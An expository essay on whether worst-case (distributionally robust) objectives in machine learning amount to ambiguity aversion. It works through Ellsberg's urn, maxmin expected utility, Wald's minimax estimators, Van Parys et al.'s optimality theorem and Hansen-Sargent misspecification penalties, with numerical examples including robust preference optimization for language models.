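# Do machine learning's worst-case objectives need a defense of ambiguity aversion?

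## Worst-case training and ambiguity aversion: one formula, two readings

Ambiguity aversion is a preference for bets with known odds over bets with unknown odds that no single probability distribution can explain. Economists have studied it since the 1960s and still disagree about whether it is a sensible response to limited information or a mistake. Worst-case training is a family of machine learning methods with roots in statistics, operations research and control theory. A designer who does not trust her estimate of the data a model will encounter specifies a range of possible distributions and picks the model whose worst performance across that range is best. Apart from a minus sign, her formula is the one economists use to describe ambiguity-averse people. She may therefore have adopted ambiguity aversion and need to defend it, or she may only be using the same mathematics.

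### Training on the average and training on the worst case

A machine learning model is a function with adjustable numbers in it, its parameters. Training is a search for parameter values that make the loss small, where the loss is a number that measures how badly the model did on a given case. Write $x$ for the parameter values, $Z$ for the case that turns up and $\ell(x,Z)$ for the loss. If $Z$ follows a probability distribution $P$, the ordinary objective is

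$$\min_x \; \mathbb{E}_P[\ell(x,Z)],$$

where $\mathbb{E}_P$ is the average with the probabilities of $P$ as weights. In practice nobody has $P$. The designer has a finite sample of training cases and puts the frequencies in that sample in its place. That can go wrong: as Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, point out, the choice that looks best under an estimated distribution can depend heavily on errors in the estimate.

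Distributionally robust optimization (DRO), the general name for worst-case training of this sort, replaces the one distribution with a set $\mathcal{P}$ of them, the ambiguity set:

$$\min_x \; \max_{P \in \mathcal{P}} \; \mathbb{E}_P[\ell(x,Z)].$$

The formula finds each model's highest expected loss across the distributions in the set, then selects the model for which that loss is lowest. The worst case here is a distribution, which still averages over many individual cases. Robust optimization, a related method, guards against the worst single value of $Z$ and can be too cautious for that reason.

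The worst-case objective depends heavily on which distributions the set contains. Herbert Scarf, whom Kuhn and his co-authors credit with pioneering the approach in 1958, asked how much stock a seller should order if he knows only the mean and variance of demand. His set contains every distribution with that mean and variance. Designers with plenty of data more often use a ball around the sample frequencies, meaning all distributions within a chosen distance of them. If that distance is zero, the set contains only one distribution and the worst-case objective becomes the ordinary one.

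A current example comes from language models, the systems behind chatbots. Developers often fine-tune these models on preferences. A person or another model marks the better of two answers to the same prompt. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the language model directly on these labels, without first building a separate model of what raters like. In *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization*, Kim, Verma and colleagues (2025) apply the worst case only to the labels. They argue that the developer controls where the prompts and answers come from, whereas raters err, contradict themselves and change their minds, and a larger sample does not fix that.

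Take one pair of answers, A and B, and suppose that eight raters in ten chose A, so that the estimated probability of the label "A is better" is $q = 0.8$. Write $\ell_A$ for the loss the language model incurs if the label favours A, and $\ell_B$ for its loss if the label favours B. The ordinary loss for the pair is $0.8\,\ell_A + 0.2\,\ell_B$. Kim and her colleagues let the probability be any $p$ that satisfies

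$$\frac{(p-q)^2}{q(1-q)} \le \rho,$$

which defines a ball of radius $\rho$ in a measure of distance that statisticians call chi-squared. With $\rho = 0.04$ the condition becomes $(p-0.8)^2 \le 0.04 \times 0.16 = 0.0064$, so $p$ can lie anywhere from 0.72 to 0.88. The expected loss is a straight line in $p$, so its highest point is at one end of that range. If a label for B would cost the model more, the worst probability is 0.72. If a label for A would cost it more, the worst probability is 0.88.

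Suppose that the model's current parameters imply a probability of 0.6 that A is the better answer. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the label that occurs, so $\ell_A$ is about 0.51 and $\ell_B$ about 0.92. Because the loss is larger for a B label, the worst $p$ is 0.72, and the loss for the pair is about 0.62, compared with 0.59 under the ordinary objective. More importantly, training on this pair alone would push the model's probability for A up to 0.8 under the ordinary objective but only to 0.72 under the worst-case one. Robustness here only makes the model somewhat less confident. Kim and colleagues prove this in general: their worst-case loss equals the ordinary DPO loss plus a penalty on the model's confidence, which is large where raters split and zero where they are unanimous. They report that, in tests with deliberately corrupted preference data, the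 method was more robust than plain DPO and earlier worst-case variants of it.

### Ellsberg's urn

The thought experiment behind most work on ambiguity comes from a 1961 paper by the economist Daniel Ellsberg, *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*. His urn held 90 balls. Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2008), in *The Subjective Approach to Ambiguity*, keep the structure but use 120 balls, of which 40 are black and the other 80 are red or yellow in a proportion the bettor doesn't know. Someone draws one ball, and each of four bets pays 10 or nothing.

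| Bet | Black ball | Red ball | Yellow ball |
|---|---|---|---|
| on black | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| on red | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| on black or yellow | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| on red or yellow | 0 | 10 | 10 |

When offered a bet on black or on red, people usually choose black. When offered black-or-yellow or red-or-yellow, they usually choose red-or-yellow. Both times they choose the bet whose odds they know. The chance of black is exactly one third, while the chance of red could be anything from zero to two thirds. The chance of red-or-yellow is exactly two thirds, while the chance of black-or-yellow could be anything from one third to one.

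Yet no probability distribution over the three colours makes both choices come out best. All the bets have the same prize, so someone who acts on a single distribution simply takes the bet more likely to win. Taking black over red then requires $P(\text{black}) > P(\text{red})$. Taking red-or-yellow over black-or-yellow requires

$$P(\text{red}) + P(\text{yellow}) > P(\text{black}) + P(\text{yellow}),$$

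and once $P(\text{yellow})$ drops out on both sides, that says $P(\text{red}) > P(\text{black})$. The prize could be 10 or 10,000 and the bettor timid or reckless, and the contradiction would remain.

In 1954, the statistician Leonard Savage had published a set of axioms for choice under uncertainty. Anyone who obeys them acts as though she had one probability distribution over what might happen and maximized expected utility under it, where utility is a number for how good an outcome is to her. If she also updates her probabilities by Bayes' rule as evidence comes in, she is a Bayesian. The urn example challenges one of the axioms, the sure-thing principle. Under this principle, if two options have the same outcome in some event, that outcome should not affect the choice between them.

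In the urn, that event is a yellow ball. The bets on black and on red both pay nothing on yellow. Raising that payment to 10 turns them into the bets on black-or-yellow and on red-or-yellow. So anyone who chooses black over red ought to choose black-or-yellow over red-or-yellow, but most people then choose red-or-yellow. The argument for the principle is that if the ball is not yellow, each choice is between 10 on black and 10 on red, and if it is yellow, both bets pay the same. A preference that holds in one event and makes no difference in the other should hold before anyone knows which event has occurred.

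I think the usual chooser would answer that the effect of the payment on yellow depends on the bet it is added to. Adding it to a bet on red produces a bet with known odds, whereas adding it to a bet on black turns known odds into unknown ones. The sure-thing principle does not allow payoffs in separate events to interact in this way, and much of the dispute about ambiguity aversion is over whether such an interaction is ever a good reason for a choice. Ellsberg put the problem to leading theorists of his day and found that some kept to the axioms, some broke them cheerfully, and some broke them and felt guilty. When Ellsberg last tested him, Savage was among those who wished to stand by choices that violated the principle.

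Experimenters have since found the pattern among students, actuaries and executives (Machina and Siniscalchi 2013, *Ambiguity and Ambiguity Aversion*). The aversion shrinks but does not vanish when people price each bet separately instead of comparing two, and many people prefer the unknown odds when the chance of winning is small. Dembo, Kariv and colleagues (2026), in *Ever since Ellsberg*, analysed 154 people who divided money among three assets. One asset paid off with a known probability of one third, and the other two shared the remaining two thirds in unknown proportion. The subjects' choices fitted expected utility about as well as those of people who knew all the odds. Ambiguity aversion was mild on average but varied between people. A model of the worst-case type explained 42.9 percent of the subjects better, and a model with one fixed distribution explained 44.8 percent better.

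### Maxmin expected utility

The best-known description of the usual choices is the rule in Gilboa and Schmeidler's *Maxmin Expected Utility with Non-Unique Prior* (1989). In their model, the bettor has too little information to settle on one distribution, so she keeps a set of them, which economists call a set of priors. She values each option by its lowest expected utility over the set and takes the option with the highest value. Gilboa and Schmeidler derived this rule, maxmin expected utility (MEU), from axioms that weaken Savage's requirements.

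For the urn, the set contains every distribution that gives black a probability of one third, red any probability from zero to two thirds, and yellow the rest. The payoffs count as utilities.

| Bet | Distribution that makes it worst | MEU value |
|---|---|---|
| on black | any (always one third) | 10/3 |
| on red | no red balls | 0 |
| on black or yellow | all 80 unknown balls red | 10/3 |
| on red or yellow | any (always two thirds) | 20/3 |

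Under MEU, black beats red by 10/3 to 0, and red-or-yellow beats black-or-yellow by 20/3 to 10/3, which matches the usual choices. MEU avoids the contradiction by valuing different bets under different distributions. It values the bet on red as though the urn held no red balls and the bet on black-or-yellow as though it held eighty. No urn can fit both descriptions, and a Bayesian has to value all four bets under the same distribution.

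The set in the table is extreme. It oddly makes black-or-yellow worth no more than black alone, although black-or-yellow also pays on yellow. Machina and Siniscalchi note that a milder set also works, as long as its probabilities for the colour in doubt range from below one third to above one third. If the bettor is sure that between 36 and 48 of the balls are red, for instance, the bet on red is worth 3 and the bet on black-or-yellow 6. Both are still worth less than their rivals, at 10/3 and 20/3, but black-or-yellow is now worth more than black alone.

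### The same formula

Now let utility be negative loss, $u(x,Z) = -\ell(x,Z)$. The lowest expected utility of an option is then minus its highest expected loss, and to make the lowest utility as high as possible is to make the highest loss as low as possible:

$$\max_x \min_{P \in \mathcal{P}} \mathbb{E}_P[u(x,Z)] \;=\; -\min_x \max_{P \in \mathcal{P}} \mathbb{E}_P[\ell(x,Z)].$$

The same $x$ solves both problems.

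| | Worst-case training | MEU |
|---|---|---|
| What one chooses | parameters of a model | a bet, or any other act |
| What one does not know | the data the model will meet | the colour of the ball |
| The set of distributions | ambiguity set | set of priors |
| The rule | lowest worst-case expected loss | highest worst-case expected utility |
| Where the set comes from | the designer writes it down | the theorist infers it from choices |

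Worst-case training and ambiguity aversion share more than notation. Suppose the four bets are candidate models, and each model's loss is 10 minus what the bet pays. The worst-case expected losses are 20/3 for black, 10 for red, 20/3 for black-or-yellow and 10/3 for red-or-yellow. A worst-case training procedure therefore picks black over red, and red-or-yellow over black-or-yellow. This ranking breaks the sure-thing principle, just as the bettors' does. Someone who uses a worst-case objective has to accept this, but she can deny that the ranking expresses her own preferences.

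The formula can therefore be read in two ways. On the normative reading, a designer who chooses a model by its worst-case expected loss holds that unknown odds are bad in themselves and that a rational chooser may give something up to avoid them, and she needs to defend that view. On the instrumental reading, she uses the worst-case objective because it gives low loss on new data, or a guarantee about how large the loss can get, and she may have any attitude to ambiguity or none.

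The literature on DRO contains material for both readings. Kuhn and colleagues write in their survey that psychology and neuroscience support the worst-case criterion, because "many decision-makers have a low tolerance for distributional ambiguity". They cite Ellsberg, brain-imaging studies and an experiment with rhesus macaques, and they count MEU among the theoretical underpinnings of the field. This favours the normative reading but does not establish it. Many people dislike unknown odds, though the evidence from Dembo and colleagues suggests that the pattern is patchy. The dislike gives a designer a reason to use the criterion on behalf of clients who share it, but its prevalence does not show that it is reasonable. Al-Najjar and Weinstein, who think the usual choices are a mistake, observe that plenty of people also let money already spent sway their decisions, and that economics teachers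 have not revised the textbooks to accommodate them.

Five years earlier, Kuhn, Mohajerin Esfahani and colleagues (2019) had introduced the same objective on different grounds in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization*, starting from the optimizer's curse. If ten models are equally good but each estimated loss is a little too high or too low by chance, a designer who picks the model with the lowest estimate will probably pick one whose estimate is too low. On average, its loss on new data will be higher than estimated, even if every estimate is unbiased. Optimizing for the worst case over all distributions within a given distance of the data protects her against estimation errors up to that size. This argument doesn't depend on anyone's preferences, so a designer who accepts all of Savage's axioms could take it seriously, though she might still ask why the worst distribution within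 that distance should determine her choice.

In the language-model example, a developer could arrive at a probability of 0.72 for that pair of answers in three ways, and the trained model would be the same each time. She could take the worst case over a ball of radius 0.04. She could use the equivalent penalty on confidence, which involves no set of distributions, because overconfident models had given her trouble before. Or she could simply believe that the chance is 0.72, as a Bayesian might who knew that raters lean towards longer answers and that A was the longer one. The finished model can't show whether she is ambiguity-averse or a Bayesian, because it is a single choice and telling them apart takes a pattern of choices, like the two in the urn example.

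### Who might have the attitude

Besides the designer, two other candidates could have an attitude to ambiguity. The first is the trained predictor, the fixed function that training produces. In the preference example, this is the finished language model, which turns a prompt into probabilities for the next stretch of text. The radius and the interval from 0.72 to 0.88 belonged to the training procedure, and the finished model need not contain either. The second is a run-time agent, a system that plans, acts, observes the results and revises its estimates as it goes. For example, a program that orders stock for a warehouse every week might keep a set of possible demand distributions and order the quantity that does best under the worst of them. That set is part of the running system, and the program's choices would show the same pattern as the choices in the urn example.

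The designer, the predictor and the warehouse program need not share an attitude to ambiguity. A designer who doesn't mind ambiguity can build the ambiguity-averse warehouse program because its owner asked for it, and a designer who strongly dislikes unknown odds can train for the worst case and end up with a predictor that has no such dislike. Kuhn and colleagues survey single-stage problems, in which the designer decides once and the uncertainty resolves afterwards. But the trouble that Al-Najjar and Weinstein find with ambiguity aversion begins when someone makes a plan, learns something and has to choose again. The warehouse program does this every week, a designer does it whenever she retrains on new data, and a fixed predictor never does it.

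## Worst-case training as a rule for choosing statistical procedures

The strongest argument for the instrumental reading comes from statistical decision theory, which the mathematician Abraham Wald developed from 1939 onwards. Statisticians in this tradition compare methods of handling data before seeing any data, by working out how well each method would do under each distribution that might be the true one. A designer who ranks methods by their worst case can say that she is doing ordinary statistics and that her choice does not depend on her attitude to ambiguity.

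### Procedures and their risk functions

Wald (1950), in *Statistical Decision Functions*, considers a buyer who must accept or reject a lot of manufactured goods. She would accept it if she knew that few units were defective, but inspecting every unit costs too much, so she inspects a sample. She adopts in advance a complete rule for which units to inspect and what to decide after each possible result. Wald calls this procedure a decision function. Training a model also follows a rule of this kind, since a learning algorithm maps every possible training set to parameter values, and a designer who picks an objective is picking such a map.

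Suppose for a moment that the truth is some particular $\theta$. The probability of each possible sample then follows, and so does the expected loss of a procedure $\delta$ over all the samples $X$ that might arrive:

$$R(\theta,\delta)=\mathbb{E}_\theta[\ell(\delta(X),\theta)].$$

Considered across all values of $\theta$, this is the procedure's risk function. (Wald also counts the cost of collecting the data.)

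Sometimes one procedure's risk function lies at or below another's everywhere. Wald's example is a person who judges from nine measurements whether an unknown average is below zero. Using the mean of the measurements is never worse than using their median, and it is strictly better unless the true average is so near zero that either answer would count as correct. Preferring the mean requires no particular attitude to ambiguity. The economist Charles Manski (2019), in *Econometrics for Decision Making*, calls this kind of preference "close to universally accepted".

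More often the risk functions cross, and each procedure is better under some truths. Manski's view is that there is then no clearly best way to choose. Wald's minimax rule is one way: take the procedure whose risk function has the lowest peak,

$$\min_\delta \max_\theta R(\theta,\delta).$$

### Estimating an error rate

A designer tests a classifier on 100 independent cases, counts $X$ errors and wants to estimate its true error rate $p$. Her loss is the squared difference between estimate and truth. The obvious procedure is to report $X/100$. This estimate is right on average, so its risk is its variance, $p(1-p)/100$, which peaks at 0.0025 when $p$ is one half.

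The minimax procedure is to report $(X+5)/110$, which pulls every estimate a little towards one half. After 20 errors, for example, she would report 0.227 instead of 0.20. The risk is the variance plus the square of the bias:

$$\frac{100\,p(1-p)+(5-10p)^2}{110^2}=\frac{25}{12{,}100}\approx 0.00207.$$

The terms in $p$ cancel, so the risk is the same whatever the truth.

No procedure has a lower peak risk than $(X+5)/110$. Consider a Bayesian whose prior, her probability distribution over the possible truths, is the one she would reach if she began by giving equal weight to small intervals of equal length in $\log(p/(1-p))$ and then saw ten cases, five of them errors. After the test she would report exactly $(X+5)/110$, because it has the lowest average risk under her prior, 0.00207. A rival with a peak below 0.00207 would also have an average below 0.00207, which is impossible because 0.00207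 is the lowest average. By Wald's general test, a procedure is minimax if it is best on average for some prior and its peak risk equals that average.

| True error rate | Risk of $X/100$ | Risk of $(X+5)/110$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.00250 | 0.00207 |
| 0.30 | 0.00210 | 0.00207 |
| 0.20 | 0.00160 | 0.00207 |
| 0.10 | 0.00090 | 0.00207 |
| 0.02 | 0.00020 | 0.00207 |

The minimax procedure lowers the peak risk by about 17 percent, but it does worse than $X/100$ whenever $p$ is more than about 0.21 away from one half. At an error rate of 0.02, its risk is ten times as high. Few people test a classifier that they expect to be wrong half the time. A designer who is sure that her classifier errs less than 29 percent of the time should prefer $X/100$ to this minimax procedure, or else apply the minimax rule to that smaller range of error rates, which would yield a different estimator.

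### A guarantee for users of any attitude

Ellsberg's bettor faces a single draw at odds she doesn't know, and her choice shows how she values such odds. By contrast, the statement that $(X+5)/110$ has an expected squared error of 0.00207 for every $p$ is a theorem about sampling. It involves only known odds, because each value of $p$ fixes the probability of every possible count, and proving it doesn't require putting a weight on any value of $p$. Manski remarks that the usual criteria in Wald's theory don't involve inference. The procedure maps data to a decision, and the person using it need not form a belief about the truth.

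The guarantee also holds for people who disagree about how to act when odds are unknown. If the risk is at most 0.00207 at every $p$, so is its average under any prior, and a Bayesian can rely on the bound. A designer who releases an estimator or a trained model to customers whose circumstances she can't foresee can therefore fairly claim to offer them a bound. She doesn't need the psychology that Kuhn and colleagues cite in support of worst-case criteria, because Wald's theory, as Manski stresses, is about how to decide and doesn't describe how people actually decide.

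This defends Wald's rule, but DRO with an ambiguity set around the sample is not quite Wald's rule. Wald's rule compares procedures before there are any data, by their maximum risk over the possible truths. A designer who uses DRO waits for the data, draws a ball around the sample frequencies, and maximizes expected loss over that ball as a step in the procedure. That step doesn't guarantee a good risk function, and a procedure can be minimax without it, as $(X+5)/110$ is. The designer therefore needs a further reason to think DRO is a good procedure by a standard she can set in advance.

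### When DRO is the optimal procedure

*From Data to Decisions* (Van Parys, Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn, 2021) supplies one. Suppose the designer must now decide whether to use her classifier or send the cases to a human expert. The expert never errs and costs 0.25 per case. The classifier costs nothing when it is right and 1 when it is wrong, so its expected cost is its error rate. It made 20 errors in 100 test cases.

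Write $c(x,P)$ for the expected cost of decision $x$ if $P$ is the true distribution. The designer doesn't know $P$, so she uses a predictor $\hat c(x,\hat P)$, a function that turns the sample frequencies $\hat P$ into an estimate of that cost, and then takes the decision with the lowest estimate. The ordinary predictor is the average cost in the sample, here 0.20 for the classifier. Van Parys and colleagues object that in large samples the true cost of a fixed decision typically exceeds this estimate about half the time. They call the probability of such an event out-of-sample disappointment:

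$$\Pr{}_P\big[\,c(x,P)>\hat c(x,\hat P)\,\big].$$

They then optimize over the predictors themselves, allowing every continuous function of the sample frequencies. They seek the lowest possible predicted cost for every decision and every sample, while requiring disappointment to shrink at least as fast as $e^{-rn}$, to first order in the exponent, as the number of cases $n$ grows. This requirement must hold under every distribution that might have generated the data. The designer chooses the rate $r$.

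One would expect some predictors to be lower on some samples and others on other samples, with no overall winner. Van Parys and colleagues prove that there is one:

$$\hat c_r(x,\hat P)=\max_P\big\{c(x,P): D(\hat P\,\|\,P)\le r\big\},\qquad D(\hat P\,\|\,P)=\sum_i \hat P(i)\log\frac{\hat P(i)}{P(i)}.$$

$D$ is the relative entropy, which measures how far the sample frequencies are from those expected under $P$. So the best predictor is a worst case over an ambiguity set, even though the candidates did not have to take that form. DRO, which chooses the decision with the lowest $\hat c_r$, is likewise optimal among all procedures that meet the constraint for the decision they select.

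The ambiguity set enters the proof through Sanov's theorem, a result about the probability of unusual samples. If $P$ is true, frequencies close to $\hat P$ occur with probability roughly $e^{-nD(\hat P\|P)}$. Any $P$ whose distance from the observed frequencies is less than $r$ therefore produces samples like this one with probability greater than $e^{-rn}$. If the designer predicts a cost below $c(x,P)$ on such samples and $P$ is true, she will be disappointed more often than the constraint allows. Her prediction must therefore be at least $c(x,P)$ for every $P$ within distance $r$. Distributions farther away produce such samples so rarely that she can ignore them. The lowest prediction that meets these conditions is the maximum of $c(x,P)$ over the ball, whose radius $r$ is the rate she asked for. She need not treat the ball as a confidence region for the true distribution.

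With $r=0.05$, the 20 errors in 100 cases give a set of error rates from about 0.095 to 0.34. The classifier's predicted cost is the highest of these, 0.34, so the designer chooses the expert at 0.25. The set also allows for outcomes missing from the sample, and the predicted cost would still be about 0.049 if the classifier had made no errors. Many other DRO methods use sets containing only distributions over outcomes in the sample, and would predict a cost of zero.

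This optimality is only asymptotic. For finite samples, Van Parys and colleagues prove that the probability of disappointment is at most $(n+1)^d e^{-rn}$, where $d$ is the number of possible outcomes. With two outcomes and $r=0.05$, this bound exceeds 1, and so is uninformative, until the test has about 215 cases. At 500 cases it is below four in a million. For two outcomes, a standard inequality gives a tighter bound, which is at most 0.7 percent at 100 cases. Their finite-sample bound does not carry over to continuous outcomes.

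A fixed $r$ also keeps the procedure just as cautious when there is more data. If the classifier made 200,000 errors in a million cases, its predicted cost would still be 0.34, because the designer would be demanding odds against disappointment of about $e^{50{,}000}$ to one. A designer who accepted a one percent chance of disappointment would let $r$ shrink roughly as $4.6/n$, but the optimality theorem assumes a constant $r$.

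### Whether wanting a guarantee is already an attitude

Van Parys and colleagues minimize the cost that the designer can promise, and the cost she will actually bear enters only through the constraint. They consider minimizing the actual cost directly, in the worst case or on average, and call that remedy naive. Their theorem suits a designer who must quote a figure in a contract and pay a penalty if costs run over. The lowest figure she can quote under the constraint is 0.25, with the expert. But if a designer only bears the actual cost, and thought all error rates equally likely before the test, she now expects the classifier's error rate to be 21/102, or about 0.21, and she uses the classifier.

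The demand that the constraint hold under every distribution explains little of the difference between these two designers. A Bayesian whose prior rules nothing out arrives at the same predictor by asking only that the probability of disappointment, averaged over her prior, shrink at rate $r$. Her prior gives some fixed positive probability to the close neighbours of any distribution within $r$ of the sample. That probability stays the same while the probabilities of disappointment shrink exponentially, so the distributions under which disappointment fades most slowly come to dominate the average. The two designers differ only in how they choose a decision. The first picks the one with the lowest predicted cost, which the Bayesian has no reason to do unless the predicted cost is what she will actually incur.

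That step looks much like the usual choice at Ellsberg's urn. The expert's cost is certain, and the designer rejects the classifier because its cost could be higher. The estimation problem has the same structure. The expected loss of $(X+5)/110$ is 0.00207 whatever the error rate, while that of $X/100$ could be anything from 0 to 0.0025. If all error rates are equally likely, the average for $X/100$ is 0.00167, so someone with that prior who chose $(X+5)/110$ would be accepting a higher average loss in exchange for certainty about the odds.

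No single prior can explain the choices of someone who follows the minimax rule at every sample size. A defender of minimax can point out that one prior does favour $(X+5)/110$, the estimator for 100 test cases. But with 10,000 test cases the minimax estimator becomes $(X+50)/10{,}100$, which corresponds to a prior much more tightly concentrated around one half. A Bayesian's beliefs about the error rate do not depend on how many cases she plans to test, so she cannot hold one prior for the smaller test and the other for the larger.

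Wald had two reasons for studying minimax procedures, neither of which was a preference for known odds. The first was that they helped him prove mathematical results about which procedures are worth considering, including the theorem that, under broad conditions, every procedure outside the Bayesian class is uniformly worse than some procedure within it. The second was that a minimax procedure seems "in general, to be a reasonable solution" when no prior exists or the experimenter doesn't know it. When she does know it, he was willing to regard the procedure with the lowest average risk as optimal.

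He also described the problem as a game in which Nature picks the truth. He conceded that "we can hardly say that Nature wishes to maximize" the loss, but thought it "perhaps not unreasonable" to act as if she did. This mild endorsement rests on not knowing the prior, which is also why the bettor in Gilboa and Schmeidler's model keeps a set of distributions. Manski points out that when a planner has only a partial subjective distribution, the statisticians' rule of maximizing the lowest average welfare is the same as the economists' MEU.

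Gilboa and Marinacci (2011) argue in *Ambiguity and the Bayesian Paradigm* that someone may accept from Savage's axioms that she ought to have a probability distribution, but the axioms provide no guidance on which one to choose, and she should hesitate to base important decisions on one chosen arbitrarily. This is a good reason to distrust an average over an arbitrary prior, but it doesn't by itself justify choosing by the worst case.

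Manski's defense of Wald's approach is more detached, since he treats minimax as one reasonable criterion among several, including minimax regret. The regret of an action under a given truth is its loss minus the loss of the best action under that truth, and the minimax regret rule selects the action whose largest regret is smallest. Manski describes the result as "uniformly nearest to optimal". In the estimation problem the two rules agree, because someone who knew $p$ would have no loss, so regret equals loss.

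Minimax regret and worst-case cost disagree about the classifier and the expert. Suppose the classifier's error rate can lie anywhere from 0.095 to 0.34. If the designer hires the expert and the true rate is 0.095, she has overspent by 0.155 per case. If she uses the classifier and the true rate is 0.34, she has overspent by only 0.09. Minimax regret therefore favours the classifier, although worst-case cost favours the expert for the same set of distributions.

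Both rules come with mathematically sound guarantees. A ceiling on cost is useful to a designer with a fixed budget, and a ceiling on regret is useful to one whose auditors will compare her with the best available option. If a designer has no such use for a ceiling on cost but still chooses the procedure with the lowest worst-case cost, she is treating her ignorance of the error rate as a reason for caution. The economists disagree about whether it is one.

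## Worst-case training as protection against a wrong model

Wald's guarantees hold for every model on the designer's list, but she may doubt that the true model is on it. The statistician George Box wrote in 1976 that all models are wrong and that scientists should look out for what is importantly wrong. A designer who agrees with him faces misspecification, which means that none of the models she considers is the true one. Infra-Bayesianism, a theory of learning agents, starts from the same premise.

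Misspecification seems to give a modeler a reason for worst-case training that doesn't depend on ambiguity aversion. She knows that her estimate of the data distribution is off, but not how far or in which direction, and she wants parameters that will still work if the real distribution is close to the one she assumed. She could reason this way and still have no preference for known odds in Ellsberg's urn experiment.

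### A reference model and a penalty

The economists Lars Peter Hansen and Thomas Sargent gave this argument its standard form. Their 2001 paper, *Acknowledging Misspecification in Macroeconomic Theory*, describes economies in which both the public and policy makers recognize that their models are approximations. Hansen and Sargent adapted their tools from control theory, where engineers want a controller to keep working when its model of the machine is slightly wrong.

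Their decision maker has one reference model $q$, her best guess. She values an option $f$ under every distribution $p$ and adds a penalty that grows with the distance of $p$ from $q$:

$$V(f)=\min_p\big\{\mathbb{E}_p[u(f)]+\lambda D(p\,\|\,q)\big\}.$$

Here $D$ is again the relative entropy, now with the candidate truth as its first argument. The weight $\lambda$ measures her trust in the reference model. If $\lambda$ is very large, the penalty for departing from $q$ is so heavy that she maximizes expected utility under $q$. If it is small, distant distributions count almost as much as $q$.

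Take a bet that pays 10 or 0, each with probability one half under the reference model, and let $\lambda=10$. Payoffs count as utilities.

| Chance of winning under $p$ | Expected payoff | Penalty | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 5.00 | 0 | 5.00 |
| 0.40 | 4.00 | 0.20 | 4.20 |
| 0.27 | 2.69 | 1.11 | 3.80 |
| 0.20 | 2.00 | 1.93 | 3.93 |
| 0 | 0 | 6.93 | 6.93 |

The lowest sum is 3.80, so the bet is worth 3.80 to her instead of 5. With $\lambda=100$ it would be worth 4.88, and with $\lambda=1$ only 0.69.

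Hansen and Sargent also studied a version with a hard limit, where she takes the worst case over every $p$ whose relative entropy from $q$ is below some radius. This is DRO with a ball around the reference model. With a radius of 0.111, the chance of winning can fall to 0.27, so she values the bet at 2.69, its expected payoff at that chance.

The weight need not depend on temperament. Hansen and Sargent, in *Wanting Robustness in Macroeconomics*, propose setting it with the detection error probability, which is the chance that a statistician with the available data would confuse the reference model with the worst-case one. In the example, she must distinguish a winning chance of 0.50 from one of 0.27. After ten past bets she would pick the wrong one about 22 percent of the time, so it is reasonable to guard against the worst case. After a hundred she would be wrong about 1 percent of the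 time, and a designer who still used $\lambda=10$ would be guarding against a model that her data had almost ruled out.

### The same value without any doubt

Now consider a second person, who is certain that the chance of winning is one half but has exponential utility, $-e^{-x/10}$ for a payoff of $x$. The bet gives her an expected utility of

$$\tfrac12\big(-e^{-1}\big)+\tfrac12(-1)\approx-0.684.$$

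The sure payoff with the same utility is $-10\log 0.684$, which is 3.80. This is no coincidence of the chosen numbers. For every option, reference model and weight,

$$\min_p\big\{\mathbb{E}_p[u(f)]+\lambda D(p\,\|\,q)\big\}=-\lambda\log\mathbb{E}_q\big[e^{-u(f)/\lambda}\big].$$

The left side describes someone who doubts $q$, and the right side describes someone who trusts it completely and dislikes variation in her payoff. *Misspecification-Averse Estimation* (Andrews, Li and Shang, 2026) notes that ranking training procedures by the penalized worst case gives the same order as trusting the model and replacing each loss $\ell$ with $e^{\ell/\lambda}$. A developer who fears that her data are unrepresentative and a colleague who thinks them perfect but regards large errors as disproportionately bad would train the same model, so we can't tell from the objective which of them chose it.

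A pattern of choices can reveal the user of a hard set at Ellsberg's urn, but it cannot reveal the user of a relative-entropy penalty when every option depends on the doubtful model. Strzalecki (2011), in *Axiomatic Foundations of Multiplier Preferences*, proved that within a broad family of cautious rules that includes MEU, the sure-thing principle singles out this penalty. A designer who uses the penalty around a single reference model therefore never makes the pair of choices that violates the principle.

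The two motives lead to different valuations once a bet with known odds is available. Strzalecki describes one urn with red and black balls in unknown proportion and another with fifty of each. Someone who doubts her reference model has no reason to doubt a proportion she can count. If her reference model puts the first urn's proportion at one half, she values a bet on it at 3.80 and the same bet on the second urn at 5. The person with exponential utility values both at 3.80. A designer comparing candidate models on the same estimated data rarely has an option with known odds, so this test can seldom reveal her motive.

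In some problems, doubting the model does not change the procedure. Andrews and colleagues show that with large samples, squared error and a pure relative-entropy penalty, the best estimator is still maximum likelihood, the standard choice of someone who trusts the model. The penalty in effect exponentiates the squared error, and because both losses are symmetric around the truth, the same central estimate is best under both. The best estimator changes only if the researcher trusts some features of the model more than others, for example because one of two field teams followed the protocol and the other may not have.

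### Several models, none of them true

A designer often has more than one model, and economists had usually treated her uncertainty over which one is right as ambiguity. Cerreia-Vioglio, Hansen and colleagues (2025), in *Making Decisions under Model Misspecification*, separate this from the worry that all of them are wrong. Their example is a policy maker with several climate models. They call these structured models, meaning models with a scientific motivation, and write $Q$ for the set of them. All other distributions are unstructured, and serve only to represent ways in which the structured ones could fail. The decision maker ranks options by

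$$V(f)=\min_p\Big\{\mathbb{E}_p[u(f)]+\min_{q\in Q}c(p,q)\Big\},$$

where $c(p,q)$ is a distance that is zero only if $p$ and $q$ are the same. An unstructured distribution counts for less the farther it lies from the nearest structured model. With $c=\lambda D$ and a single model in $Q$, this is Hansen and Sargent's rule. With an infinite $\lambda$ it is MEU over $Q$.

Suppose that for the bet on 10 or 0, the structured models put the chance of winning anywhere from 0.4 to 0.6.

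| | Trusts the models | Doubts them, $\lambda=10$ |
|---|---|---|
| One model, 0.5 | 5.00 | 3.80 |
| Models from 0.4 to 0.6 | 4.00 | 2.91 |

Moving down a column adds ambiguity over models, and moving across a row adds fear of misspecification. In the last cell, the worst distribution gives a probability of winning of about 0.20, well outside the range of the models.

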